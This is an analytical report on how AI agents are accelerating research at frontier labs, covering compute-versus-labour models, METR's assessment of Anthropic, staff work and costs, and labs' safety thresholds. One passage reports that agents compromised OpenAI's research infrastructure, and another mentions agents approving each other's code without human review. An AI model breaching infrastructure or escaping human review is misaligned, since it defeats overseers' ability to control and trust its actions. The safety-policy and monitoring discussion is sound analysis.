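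*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives arguments for and against the idea that labour can make up for a shortage of compute. The argument for it is that people can use their extra time to design experiments better, choose between them more carefully and try ideas at a small scale first. Labour can also free up chips directly. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve agent found improvements that cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. The argument against it is that ideas eventually need large experiments, however carefully people prepare.

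How much automated labour can speed up such a lab depends largely on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a test using a thousandth of the computing power of a frontier training run could predict its result accurately, a lab could run a thousand tests with the computing power needed for one full run. But one of Owen's interviewees pointed out that small tests can lead researchers to reject good ideas. That could be a serious loss, because according to Epoch AI, much of the measured gain in training efficiency might come from a handful of changes that help more as training runs get larger. An agent that predicted large results from small ones better than people do might therefore help a lab with few chips more than an agent that only wrote code faster.

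### Greenblatt's rule

Greenblatt's formula, which gave the estimates of Anthropic's overall progress above, is the simplest way to combine the two inputs:

*progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45*

Doubling both labour and research compute doubles the pace of progress. Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling compute alone makes it 1.37 times as fast. If every researcher has an uplift of 2.83 and research compute doesn't change, progress is about 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace through labour alone takes an uplift of about 3.5.

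The exponents are uncertain, so the table includes Greenblatt's low and high values for labour as well.

| Exponent on labour | Progress with an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37× | 10× |
| 0.55 | 1.77× | 3.5× |
| 0.7 | 2.07× | 2.7× |

"Progress" here means better methods, not better models. Since Greenblatt attributes about a third of overall AI progress to bigger training runs, an uplift of 2.83 makes overall progress only about 1.5 times as fast. Redwood Research trusts the rule only for changes of less than about thirtyfold. The rule also describes the pace at a single moment, before the easier ideas run out.

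### When labour cannot replace compute

In Greenblatt's rule, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, is exactly 1, so more labour always helps, even if the lab's compute stays fixed. If σ is below 1, fixed compute limits how much the lab can speed up, however much labour it adds. The next table puts Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 and 0.45 into the formula Kwa used for coding and other work.

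| σ | Progress with an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift needed to double progress | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.28× | Impossible | 1.3× |
| 0.5 | 1.55× | 11× | 2.2× |
| 1 | 1.77× | 3.5× | None |
| 2 | 1.89× | 3.1× | None |

At today's uplifts, whether σ is 0.5 or 2 makes only a moderate difference. But if AI made researchers 30 times as productive, progress would be 2.1 times as fast with σ = 0.5 and 12 times as fast with σ = 2. A lab could therefore see healthy gains from AI for several years and still be close to a ceiling.

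Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving out one of the inputs, a modelling choice that is not evidence about σ. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes, partly for simplicity, that research compute alone drives progress in methods, so automated labour adds nothing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour and leaves out compute for experiments, though it acknowledges that this compute could be a bottleneck.

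### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between people and chips from 2014 to 2024. When chips become cheaper relative to researchers, a lab will usually buy more computing power per researcher, and a lot more if the two can easily replace each other.

The first model uses research compute as the input and gives σ = 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily. The second uses the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, because researchers need bigger experiments as AI models get bigger. It gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

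An example with invented numbers shows how the same facts can support both answers. If computing power halves in price relative to wages and a lab buys four times as much of it per researcher, that is a strong response, which implies that σ is 2. But if the newest models also need eight times as much computing power, each near-frontier experiment now costs four times as much relative to wages, and the lab can run only half as many per researcher. σ is then only 0.5. The lab is spending more on experiments even though they have become more expensive, which suggests that it can't easily do without them.

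The real data have the same pattern. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages, but frontier models grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

The second estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each lab's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption gives every lab the same number of near-frontier experiments in every year, so the data can't show how labs adjusted that number. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. A third may also be far too low. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024, though the two sources may define training differently. A wrong but constant ratio wouldn't change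 σ, but if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong.

The first estimate has better data, but it assumes that an experiment on a small model in 2014 would be just as informative about the models of 2024. The data also include only 27 observations, and the staff numbers count people who don't do research. The two results are therefore weak evidence for any particular value of σ, including 1.

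Later papers haven't settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still cites Whitfill and Wu on this point, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed. The second paper also reports Ho and Whitfill's estimates of whether growth in AI labour would outpace the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas once AI had fully automated the research. A value above 1 means that progress would accelerate. Their central estimates for three subfields of AI were between 1.2 and 1.9, but a lab could still run short of chips even at the top of that range.

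Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For that to happen, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since the launch of coding agents, although the effect has been growing. They want labs to publish how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI models, which would also make it much easier to estimate σ.

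### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

An outside evaluator can check directly whether a lab with more automated labour is making faster progress, without estimating σ. METR did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

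METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The public evidence for this estimate is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case 1.4 could understate its progress. The benchmarks are also becoming less informative because the best models already score close to the maximum on many of them.

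The estimate relies partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could reflect a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. With the internal models included, the faster pace looks sustained. The faster pace also surprised some people who follow these questions closely, including Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

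A faster rise in the index doesn't by itself show that AI caused the acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its own index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time labs started to develop reasoning models and focus more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Coding agents are very unlikely to have caused this, because Anthropic didn't release a preview of Claude Code until 2025. A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace of progress even if no research is automated. Because of this earlier acceleration, METR was also comparing Anthropic's recent progress with a period when the whole field was already moving quickly.

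METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. AI contributed mainly by helping researchers, not by doing major work of its own on the most important parts of training.

OpenAI's November report included its own version of the index, along with lines of code and experiments, as a measure of what its research produces. Like AECI, the index measures how good the models are, not whether people, agents or chips made them better. OpenAI's computing power grew a lot while agents were taking over more of the work, so it is also hard to separate the effects of the two here. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its counts of code and experiments, and compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks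 ease.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers move faster.

The redacted evidence includes METR's estimates of how quickly Anthropic's methods were improving, as well as details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This evidence would best show whether compute was holding researchers back. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check its reasons. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers remained significantly uncertain about it.

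Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Partway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion.

METR disclosed its possible biases. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also said that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Still, it told readers which kinds of evidence were missing, and it published the assessment alongside its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which criticises the company on another point.

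### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's estimate. If AI doubles overall progress and training compute grows at its usual rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast. Cotra allows a range of 2 to 3 times, partly because the size of the acceleration is uncertain. If labour and research compute matter equally, the labour uplift needed is the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

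Even this may be too low, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. If a lab previously had to double its research effort each year to keep progress steady, it would have to quadruple it each year to sustain twice that pace. Hiring and chip purchases won't speed up by themselves, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing. Cotra's best guess is that Anthropic's researchers would now need an uplift of about 10, though the true number could be much higher or lower.

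Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times in October, which fits surprisingly well. But Kwa's estimate from code output was only about 2.5 times in July, when the evidence seemed consistent with anything from 1.5 to 3. Newer models and generous self-reports could each explain part of the gap. Anthropic may also have given its researchers more chips, in which case they wouldn't have needed such a large speed-up.

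### A lab with faster researchers buys more chips

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that once AI helps researchers produce more ideas worth testing, each chip becomes more valuable to them. A sensible lab would therefore keep adding research compute until another chip was no longer worth its cost. Under Greenblatt's rule, and if the cost of extra compute stays the same, the lab would stop when compute had grown by the same factor as labour.

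If labour and compute grow by the same factor, progress grows by that factor too. When both double, labour contributes a factor of 1.46 and compute a factor of 1.37, which multiply to 2. On a logarithmic scale, where the contributions add, labour's share is 55% and compute's is 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, with the remaining 20% due to other causes.

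METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but that doesn't rule out faster growth in research compute. Tadepalli also suggests that METR saw no bottleneck in compute for experiments over the next year because Anthropic can buy or reassign more of it. The interviews offer some support, as one researcher told METR they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

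Extra compute would bring METR's results much closer to Kwa's. For AI to make Anthropic's overall progress 1.8 times as fast, Greenblatt's rule requires an uplift of about 4.2 if research compute grows only at its usual rate, but 2.2 is enough if research compute grows in step with labour. An uplift of 2.2 is well within the range suggested by Anthropic's code output, although this calculation doesn't account for Cotra's point about ideas getting harder to find.

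Tadepalli infers that Anthropic bought the extra compute because a sensible company would have, but none of this shows that it did. The inference depends on the price of compute and on how quickly labs can move it.

### If compute gets more expensive

The assumption that extra compute always costs the same is probably wrong, as Tadepalli admits. To get more compute, a lab has to buy chips or take them from final training runs and paying customers. It will presumably take them from the least valuable of those uses first, so each further transfer gives up more value.

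The table applies Greenblatt's rule to several possible price rises. It attributes 20% of the acceleration to other causes and divides the rest between AI and research compute.

| Change in the cost of extra compute each time a lab doubles its research compute | Growth in research compute when labour doubles | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2× | 44% |
| 1.5× | 1.40× | 57% |
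| 2× | 1.28× | 62% |
| 2.5× | 1.23× | 64% |
| 4× | 1.16× | 68% |

Tadepalli defends the argument by pointing out that AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. This seems to mean 80% of what AI and compute explain together, which would be 64% of the whole acceleration. A 2.5-fold rise sounds extreme, but a rise of only half with each doubling has most of the same effect, bringing AI's share to 57%. So 44% is better understood as a low estimate than a central one.

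However, if labour and compute are complements, as the interviews suggest, a lab with faster researchers has more reason to buy chips even when they are expensive. Tadepalli calculates that, in that case, AI's share of the joint credit would stay below 75% even if the cost quadrupled with each doubling.

The exponent for labour may also be too high. Under Greenblatt's rule, a lab that spends its money well divides it between labour and compute in proportion to their exponents, and Epoch AI estimates that labs spend less on staff than on research compute. If labour's proper share were 40%, AI would account for only 32% of the acceleration at constant prices. This comparison is becoming less reliable because part of the money spent on running coding agents now counts as spending on labour.

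### How quickly can a lab move its chips?

Anthropic might not have had time to adjust its research compute. Tadepalli finds this unlikely and would be "shocked" if frontier labs didn't worry every month about how to allocate compute. For slow adjustment to justify giving AI 80% of the joint credit, Anthropic would need to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year.

OpenAI has published some direct evidence of how quickly a lab can reassign its chips. On 7 August 2026, it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. During the following week, the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

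These percentages imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers evidently had many other experiments ready to run, as one would expect from Tadepalli's argument. Researchers also told OpenAI that they had found new uses for chips freed by the restrictions.

Labs can't always move chips to other work so quickly. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The amount of reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams changed how they worked, because this time the problem affected the shared system, not just one model.

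Neither case quite supports Tadepalli's argument. OpenAI was moving chips from one kind of research to another, while Anthropic would have had to increase its total research compute. A lab that takes chips from paying customers loses revenue, and new data centres take much longer than a week to build. OpenAI also measured how many chips the other models received, not how much researchers learned from them. The August data are good evidence that labs can reassign chips quickly, but they are little evidence of how much extra compute Anthropic gave its researchers.

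Money may have been less of an obstacle. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that higher revenue gives a company more to spend on compute, and Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. It is unclear whether smaller developers could afford similar increases in spending.

### Both shares can be right

METR and Tadepalli may disagree less than the figures of 80% and 44% suggest. Tadepalli charitably reads METR as crediting AI with the effects of the extra research compute, because Anthropic wouldn't have needed that compute without faster researchers. This is a reasonable way to estimate what would have happened without AI, but a poor way to estimate what would happen to a lab that has AI and can't get more chips.

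Greenblatt's rule gives a rough answer to the second question. In the case where an uplift of 2.2 and a matching increase in research compute make overall progress 1.8 times as fast, the same uplift would have made progress only about 1.36 times as fast if research compute had grown at its usual rate. The agents would still have sped up the lab's progress, but by less than half as much.

This difference matters for proposals to slow AI development by limiting compute, such as the AI Futures Project's caps on compute for research and training. If Tadepalli is right, a cap on research compute would have prevented much of Anthropic's acceleration. If Anthropic's researchers instead achieved the acceleration with compute that grew no faster than usual, only a cap that cut into that usual growth would have had much effect.

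## How have jobs and hiring inside the labs changed?

Anthropic grew from 300 employees in late 2023 to about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, while handing most of its coding to Claude. So far, agents have had a much clearer effect on the daily work of lab staff than on headcount.

### Anthropic's staff in August 2025

The most detailed account of daily work inside a lab dates from August 2025, when Anthropic's best models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year.

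On average, respondents used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and thought it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. The usage figures are rough because respondents chose from ranges such as 40–60% in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the study's questionnaire. Debugging was the most common daily use (55% of respondents), followed by understanding existing code (42%) and building new features (37%).

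Employees who used Claude for a task rarely handed it over completely. More than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work, though they may have disagreed about whether that includes work they lightly check. They mostly delegated work that was easy to check, self-contained, boring or disposable, and kept strategy and design for themselves. One employee described a "cold start problem" in which Claude lacks much of what people know about their team's code, and explaining it can take longer than doing the task themselves.

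Respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. This included dashboards, documentation, extra tests and exploratory experiments. If Claude helped with 59% of all work, this new work made up about 16% of the total.

When they used Claude, Anthropic staff spent slightly less time on most kinds of task and produced considerably more. But some spent much more time on tasks, usually because they had to clean up code they hadn't written and didn't fully understand. Anthropic could not tell what people did with the hours they saved.

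Respondents had reasons to sound positive. They worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the company asked for their names in the first question. About half answered a post in an internal Slack channel, which probably attracted people with strong opinions about AI. The rest were among 207 people Anthropic contacted directly, 31% of whom replied.

The transcripts, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, also point to growing delegation. Between February and August 2025, Claude's longest run of actions without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and the average number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

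### Broader skills, less practice

Claude also let people work outside their specialities. One engineer who normally works on servers built a complex user interface, which surprised the company's designers. The security team used Claude Code mainly to understand unfamiliar code, and non-technical staff mainly for debugging. Another employee said that building something, scheduling meetings about it and revising it used to take a couple of weeks, but could now take a couple of hours with colleagues in the room.

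People who can do more of a project themselves with an AI agent spend less time waiting for specialists. A researcher no longer needs a front-end engineer to chart some results. Specialists are still needed, because a newcomer may not notice when the agent is wrong. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and that only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem.

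Some staff worried about losing hands-on experience. An engineer who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant, but learns how the system works by reading it. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer learns less. People need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by relying on it, which Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision." Some engineers do tasks by hand to stay in practice.

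Others weren't concerned. One admitted that their skills were declining but thought they could get them back if needed. Another argued that worrying about getting rusty only makes sense if programming will one day go back to the way it was. The study recorded these opinions but didn't test anyone's skills, so it isn't evidence that staff had become worse at catching Claude's mistakes, though many might not have noticed if they had.

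### The working day in 2026

In 2025, one Anthropic engineer estimated that at least 70% of their work had shifted from writing code to reviewing and revising it. Another employee said that by May 2026, people mostly came up with the ideas, and models could implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before.

A researcher's day might now begin with writing instructions for several agents. The instructions have to state the question, the data, the limit on computing power and what would count as a good result, because an agent may guess at much that a colleague would know or ask about. While the agents run, the researcher checks the results of overnight experiments, redirects an agent that has misunderstood its task, and reads the riskiest parts of the new code. The researcher may make dozens of small decisions in a day without writing any code.

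OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. This could make the job more interesting, because agents take over the dull parts, but also more tiring, because writing routine code gave people a break from hard decisions. In 2025, some of Anthropic's engineers said they missed writing code, and one found prompting Claude all day neither fun nor fulfilling.

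Supervising agents can also leave people with a poor understanding of their own projects. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that when everything works, they feel that nothing they do matters, and when everything breaks, they realise "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The person in charge may therefore be least able to help when the agents fail.

### Why review became a bottleneck

Agents can write code much faster than people can read it. If engineers at Anthropic spent a tenth of their time reviewing code in 2024, reading eight times as much code at the same speed would take up 80% of their time. Review may also have become harder, because the person who submits a change may not be able to explain code that an agent wrote.

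Engineers can review code changes less carefully, review only the riskiest ones, or let AI do some of the reviewing. Anthropic has chosen the last option and uses an automated reviewer. In the company's test on past incidents, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs.

All of those bugs had got past the checks in place at the time, so the tool evidently catches some mistakes that people miss. That makes it a useful addition to human review, but not necessarily a replacement, because it would still have missed about two thirds of the bugs. The test also covered only bugs that caused incidents, so it can't show whether the tool would catch the many other mistakes that human reviewers normally stop. If the tool also flags a lot of good code, people will have to spend time on false alarms.

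Anthropic says the bugs in this test were mistakes by its own engineers. But the tool now mostly reviews code written by Claude, and it may be worse at spotting errors made by a similar model. OpenAI faces the same risk where it lets agents approve each other's changes without human review.

### Fewer questions for colleagues

Researchers at OpenAI now ask each other for technical help less often. OpenAI reports lower attendance at office hours and fewer daily posts to one of its main internal support channels, and it isn't aware of these questions moving to another channel run by people. Agents were probably solving the researchers' technical problems instead. Researchers are unlikely to have had fewer problems, because the number of experiments per active experimenter rose during the same year.

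About half of the Anthropic employees interviewed in 2025 saw no change in how their team worked together, but others said they worked with Claude more than with any colleague. One employee said that 80–90% of their questions went to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff asked fewer questions, but acknowledged that they got better answers and learned faster.

In 2026, an Anthropic employee said work there had run on a "gift economy" of small favours between colleagues. Asking Claude instead is faster and leaves no favour to return, but the employee considered each request to it "a lost bid for human collaboration". A colleague who is asked for help learns what other people are working on, and may mention that someone tried the whole approach last year and it failed.

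### Do the labs employ fewer people?

AI labs were already growing quickly before they had coding agents. Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly* that during 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees, and OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770. Anthropic had 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to its securities filing, as summarised by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. That is nearly 18 times as many as at the end of 2023, or a doubling about every eight months.

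Some of this growth was in sales, customer support and other work outside research, but the number of researchers has almost certainly risen too. Even if all 300 employees in 2023 were researchers, there would be fewer researchers now only if less than 6% of today's staff did research. We can't tell from two totals almost three years apart whether Anthropic hired researchers more slowly after agents took over most of its coding. This is one reason Cunningham and colleagues want labs to publish separate figures for researchers and engineers.

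Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its headcount. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that the company earned more than $6.6 million per employee in the year to September 2026, up from $1.4 million in an earlier 12-month period. At the old ratio, Anthropic would have needed about 25,000 employees, rather than 5,300, to earn its current revenue.

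Anthropic's revenue per employee could be high for reasons other than AI doing the work of the missing 20,000 employees. An AI company can serve more customers largely by running more chips, and other companies do some of the selling. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). Nvidia earns even more per employee, at $7.2 million, and most of that comes from demand for its chips.

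Company totals are even less useful for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams, which belong to much larger businesses. Hiring and departures also have many causes besides automation. A lab may cut jobs because it has merged two teams or dropped a product. In its filing, Anthropic warned that employees who joined for its safety mission might leave if they felt the company wasn't living up to its values. Before attributing a job cut to automation, one would want to know whether agents had taken over the work and whether the lab still got as much of it done.

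### Junior staff

Agents are best at well-specified tasks whose results are easy to check, and labs often give such tasks to new employees. One Anthropic employee described a project that Claude finished in a day or two with very little help, and said they would have been "mildly impressed" by the same results from a junior colleague. A manager who can get that work from an agent has less reason to hire someone junior to do it.

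But agents also make junior staff more useful. A senior engineer in the 2025 study thought that AI tools made junior engineers more productive and more willing to take on bold projects. A newcomer who can ask Claude about unfamiliar code also takes up less of a senior colleague's time, which strengthens the case for hiring newcomers even if there are fewer simple tasks for them to start on.

None of this is evidence about hiring. Anthropic's questionnaire asked how many years of software experience people had, but everyone who answered already worked there. Fewer questions from junior staff could mean the company employs fewer of them, or that the same number are asking Claude instead. The number of new employees with less than three years' experience, before and after 2025, would be much better evidence.

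A lab that stops hiring juniors can still recruit experienced people from elsewhere, but this doesn't work if every lab stops hiring juniors. One senior engineer told Anthropic that they knew what a right answer should look like because they had learned to program "the hard way". New engineers will need jobs where they can develop the same judgement, unless agents develop it first.

### What agents and people cost

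OpenAI's spending on agents gives some idea of how much it values their help. In November, it spent $2,400 a day on agents for the median researcher, four times as much as in mid-August. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users' spending reached $23,000 a day. These figures are based on the list prices OpenAI charges outside customers.

| Researcher at OpenAI | Agent use per day | Over 250 workdays |
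|---|---|---|
| Median, mid-August 2026 | More than $600 | More than $150,000 |
| 90th percentile, mid-August 2026 | More than $7,000 | More than $1.75 million |
| Median, November report | $2,400 | $600,000 |
| Heaviest users, November report | Up to $23,000 | Up to $5.75 million |

Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the August figures differ by a factor of more than ten. A few people seem comfortable running many agents, while most use them more cautiously, so the average is probably well above the median. If nine researchers each used $2,400 a day and a tenth researcher used $23,000, the average would be $4,460 a day, or about $1.1 million a year.

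Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts Anthropic's staff costs at more than $100,000 per person per month, or over $1.2 million a year. EconoTimes reports that the company's personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026. The per-person figure is an average across all staff, so researchers may well cost more.

It also isn't employees' cash pay. Nolan reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the same half-year, but a $1.6 billion profit before stock-based pay and non-cash charitable donations, so those two items came to about $2.3 billion. If much of that was employee stock, and the personnel expenses include it, cash pay was far below $100,000 a month.

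At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's agents cost about half as much as an average Anthropic employee. List prices overstate what OpenAI pays to run the agents, because they also have to cover things like sales, research and profit. If running the models costs 40% of the list price, the median researcher's agents cost OpenAI $240,000 a year instead of $600,000.

However, chips that run agents for researchers can't serve customers at the same time. If customers would have paid the list price for that computing power, OpenAI gives up close to $600,000 in revenue. The true cost is closer to the list price when chips are scarce and closer to the running cost when some would otherwise sit idle.

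High spending on agents doesn't prove that they are worth the money. Researchers don't pay for them out of their own salaries, and may leave agents running on experiments of little value. But the spending can be worthwhile without replacing anyone. If a researcher costs $1.2 million a year and agents add $600,000, the total cost rises by half. If the agents also make that researcher 2.5 times as productive, as Kwa estimates for Anthropic, each unit of research labour costs 40% less.

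### Does cheaper research mean fewer researchers?

A lab that pays less for research labour can do the same research with fewer people, or keep everyone and do more research. The better choice depends partly on how easily labour can replace computing power (the elasticity of substitution, σ, from the previous section). If σ is low, the lab soon has more good experiments than its chips can run, so it should spend some of the savings on chips. If σ is high, it should move money from chips to researchers and their agents.

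The table shows how the number of researchers would change in a simple example. A lab starts by spending 55% of its research budget on people and 45% on compute, matching the weights in Greenblatt's rule. Agents then make researchers 2.5 times as productive but raise the cost of each by half, and the lab divides its budget to get the most research.

| σ | Researchers, if the budget stays the same | Budget growth needed to keep all of them |
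|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% fewer | 70% |
| 1 | 33% fewer | 50% |
| 2 | 19% fewer | 23% |

With a fixed budget, the lab employs fewer researchers in all three cases, because a third of its labour spending now goes to agents. The drop is smaller if agents cost less than the list price. At $240,000 per researcher and σ = 1, the drop is 17% instead of 33%.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times what it was a year earlier, so its research budget has presumably grown by much more than 70%. A lab with that much budget growth would keep hiring in all three cases, even though agents were doing work that it would otherwise have hired people for. Anthropic's growing headcount is therefore weak evidence that agents aren't replacing human labour. Any replacement would be easier to see at a lab with a flat budget.

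Saving on salaries also isn't the main reason for a company like Anthropic to automate. Its personnel expenses averaged about $1.6 billion a quarter in the first half of 2026, and it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. Cutting a fifth of its staff would save about $300 million a quarter, or 3% of that computing bill. Automation that helps researchers choose better experiments or make models cheaper to run could easily be worth more.

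This gives labs a good reason to keep people who use expensive chips better than agents can. Agents with poor judgement make those people more valuable, because one researcher can direct much more work and prevent a greater number of expensive mistakes. Agents with good judgement would make them less valuable, because a lab could get more research by running another agent than by hiring another person. Even a rapidly growing budget might then not create many new research jobs.

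## When do the labs' safety policies treat researchers as replaceable?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy that lists dangerous capabilities and states what the company will do when a model reaches them. For automated research, several of the capability thresholds in these policies compare the model with the company's own staff. These thresholds address whether a model could do a researcher's job more directly than hiring figures, which can't settle the question because a lab whose budget is growing quickly may keep hiring either way.

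The companies worry that models that do AI research with little help could improve faster than people develop safeguards for them. They also worry that fewer people would be following the work closely enough to notice when something goes wrong.

### Staff as a measure of danger

In March 2025, Anthropic divided its threshold for automated AI research into two levels, one for automating entry-level work and a higher one for dramatically faster progress. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect that May sets the lower level at the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". For the higher level, it uses "effective compute", which counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute behind the best models had been growing about 35-fold a year, so two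 years of progress in one would mean roughly 1,000-fold growth (35 × 35).

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also cover both replacement and speed.

| Policy | Replacement or assistance | Speed of progress | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Does all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Two years' progress in one | Protect the model from theft and argue in writing that the risk from misaligned goals is acceptable; tighter security at the higher level |
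| OpenAI, April 2025 (High) | As useful as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | – | Strengthen security |
| OpenAI, April 2025 (Critical) | A superhuman research scientist | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Does the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI", at similar cost | Substantially faster than historical rates | Strengthen security and review the safety case before large-scale use, including inside the company |
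| Anthropic, July 2026 | Stands in for all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | Two years' progress in one, plausibly due in substantial part to AI | Pursue published goals for monitoring, security and alignment |

OpenAI's High level describes an assistant, so a model could reach it without making anyone replaceable. Its Critical level has the most drastic consequence in the table, but a lab could double its pace of progress and still be far below the fivefold speed-up that level describes.

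Anthropic changed its threshold between its February and August 2026 risk reports, and it lists version 3.4, effective 8 July, as its current policy. A model that could do every junior researcher's job but not a senior one's would have crossed the replacement threshold in 2025 but would not cross it today. The other route, doubling the pace of progress, has more conditions, and doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough by itself. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic compares its progress both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

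The consequences have changed too. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic now commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its public Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", is to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by both people and AI systems. Anthropic also plans systematic alignment assessments and ambitious security research. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them on its own.

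### Could Claude replace a junior colleague?

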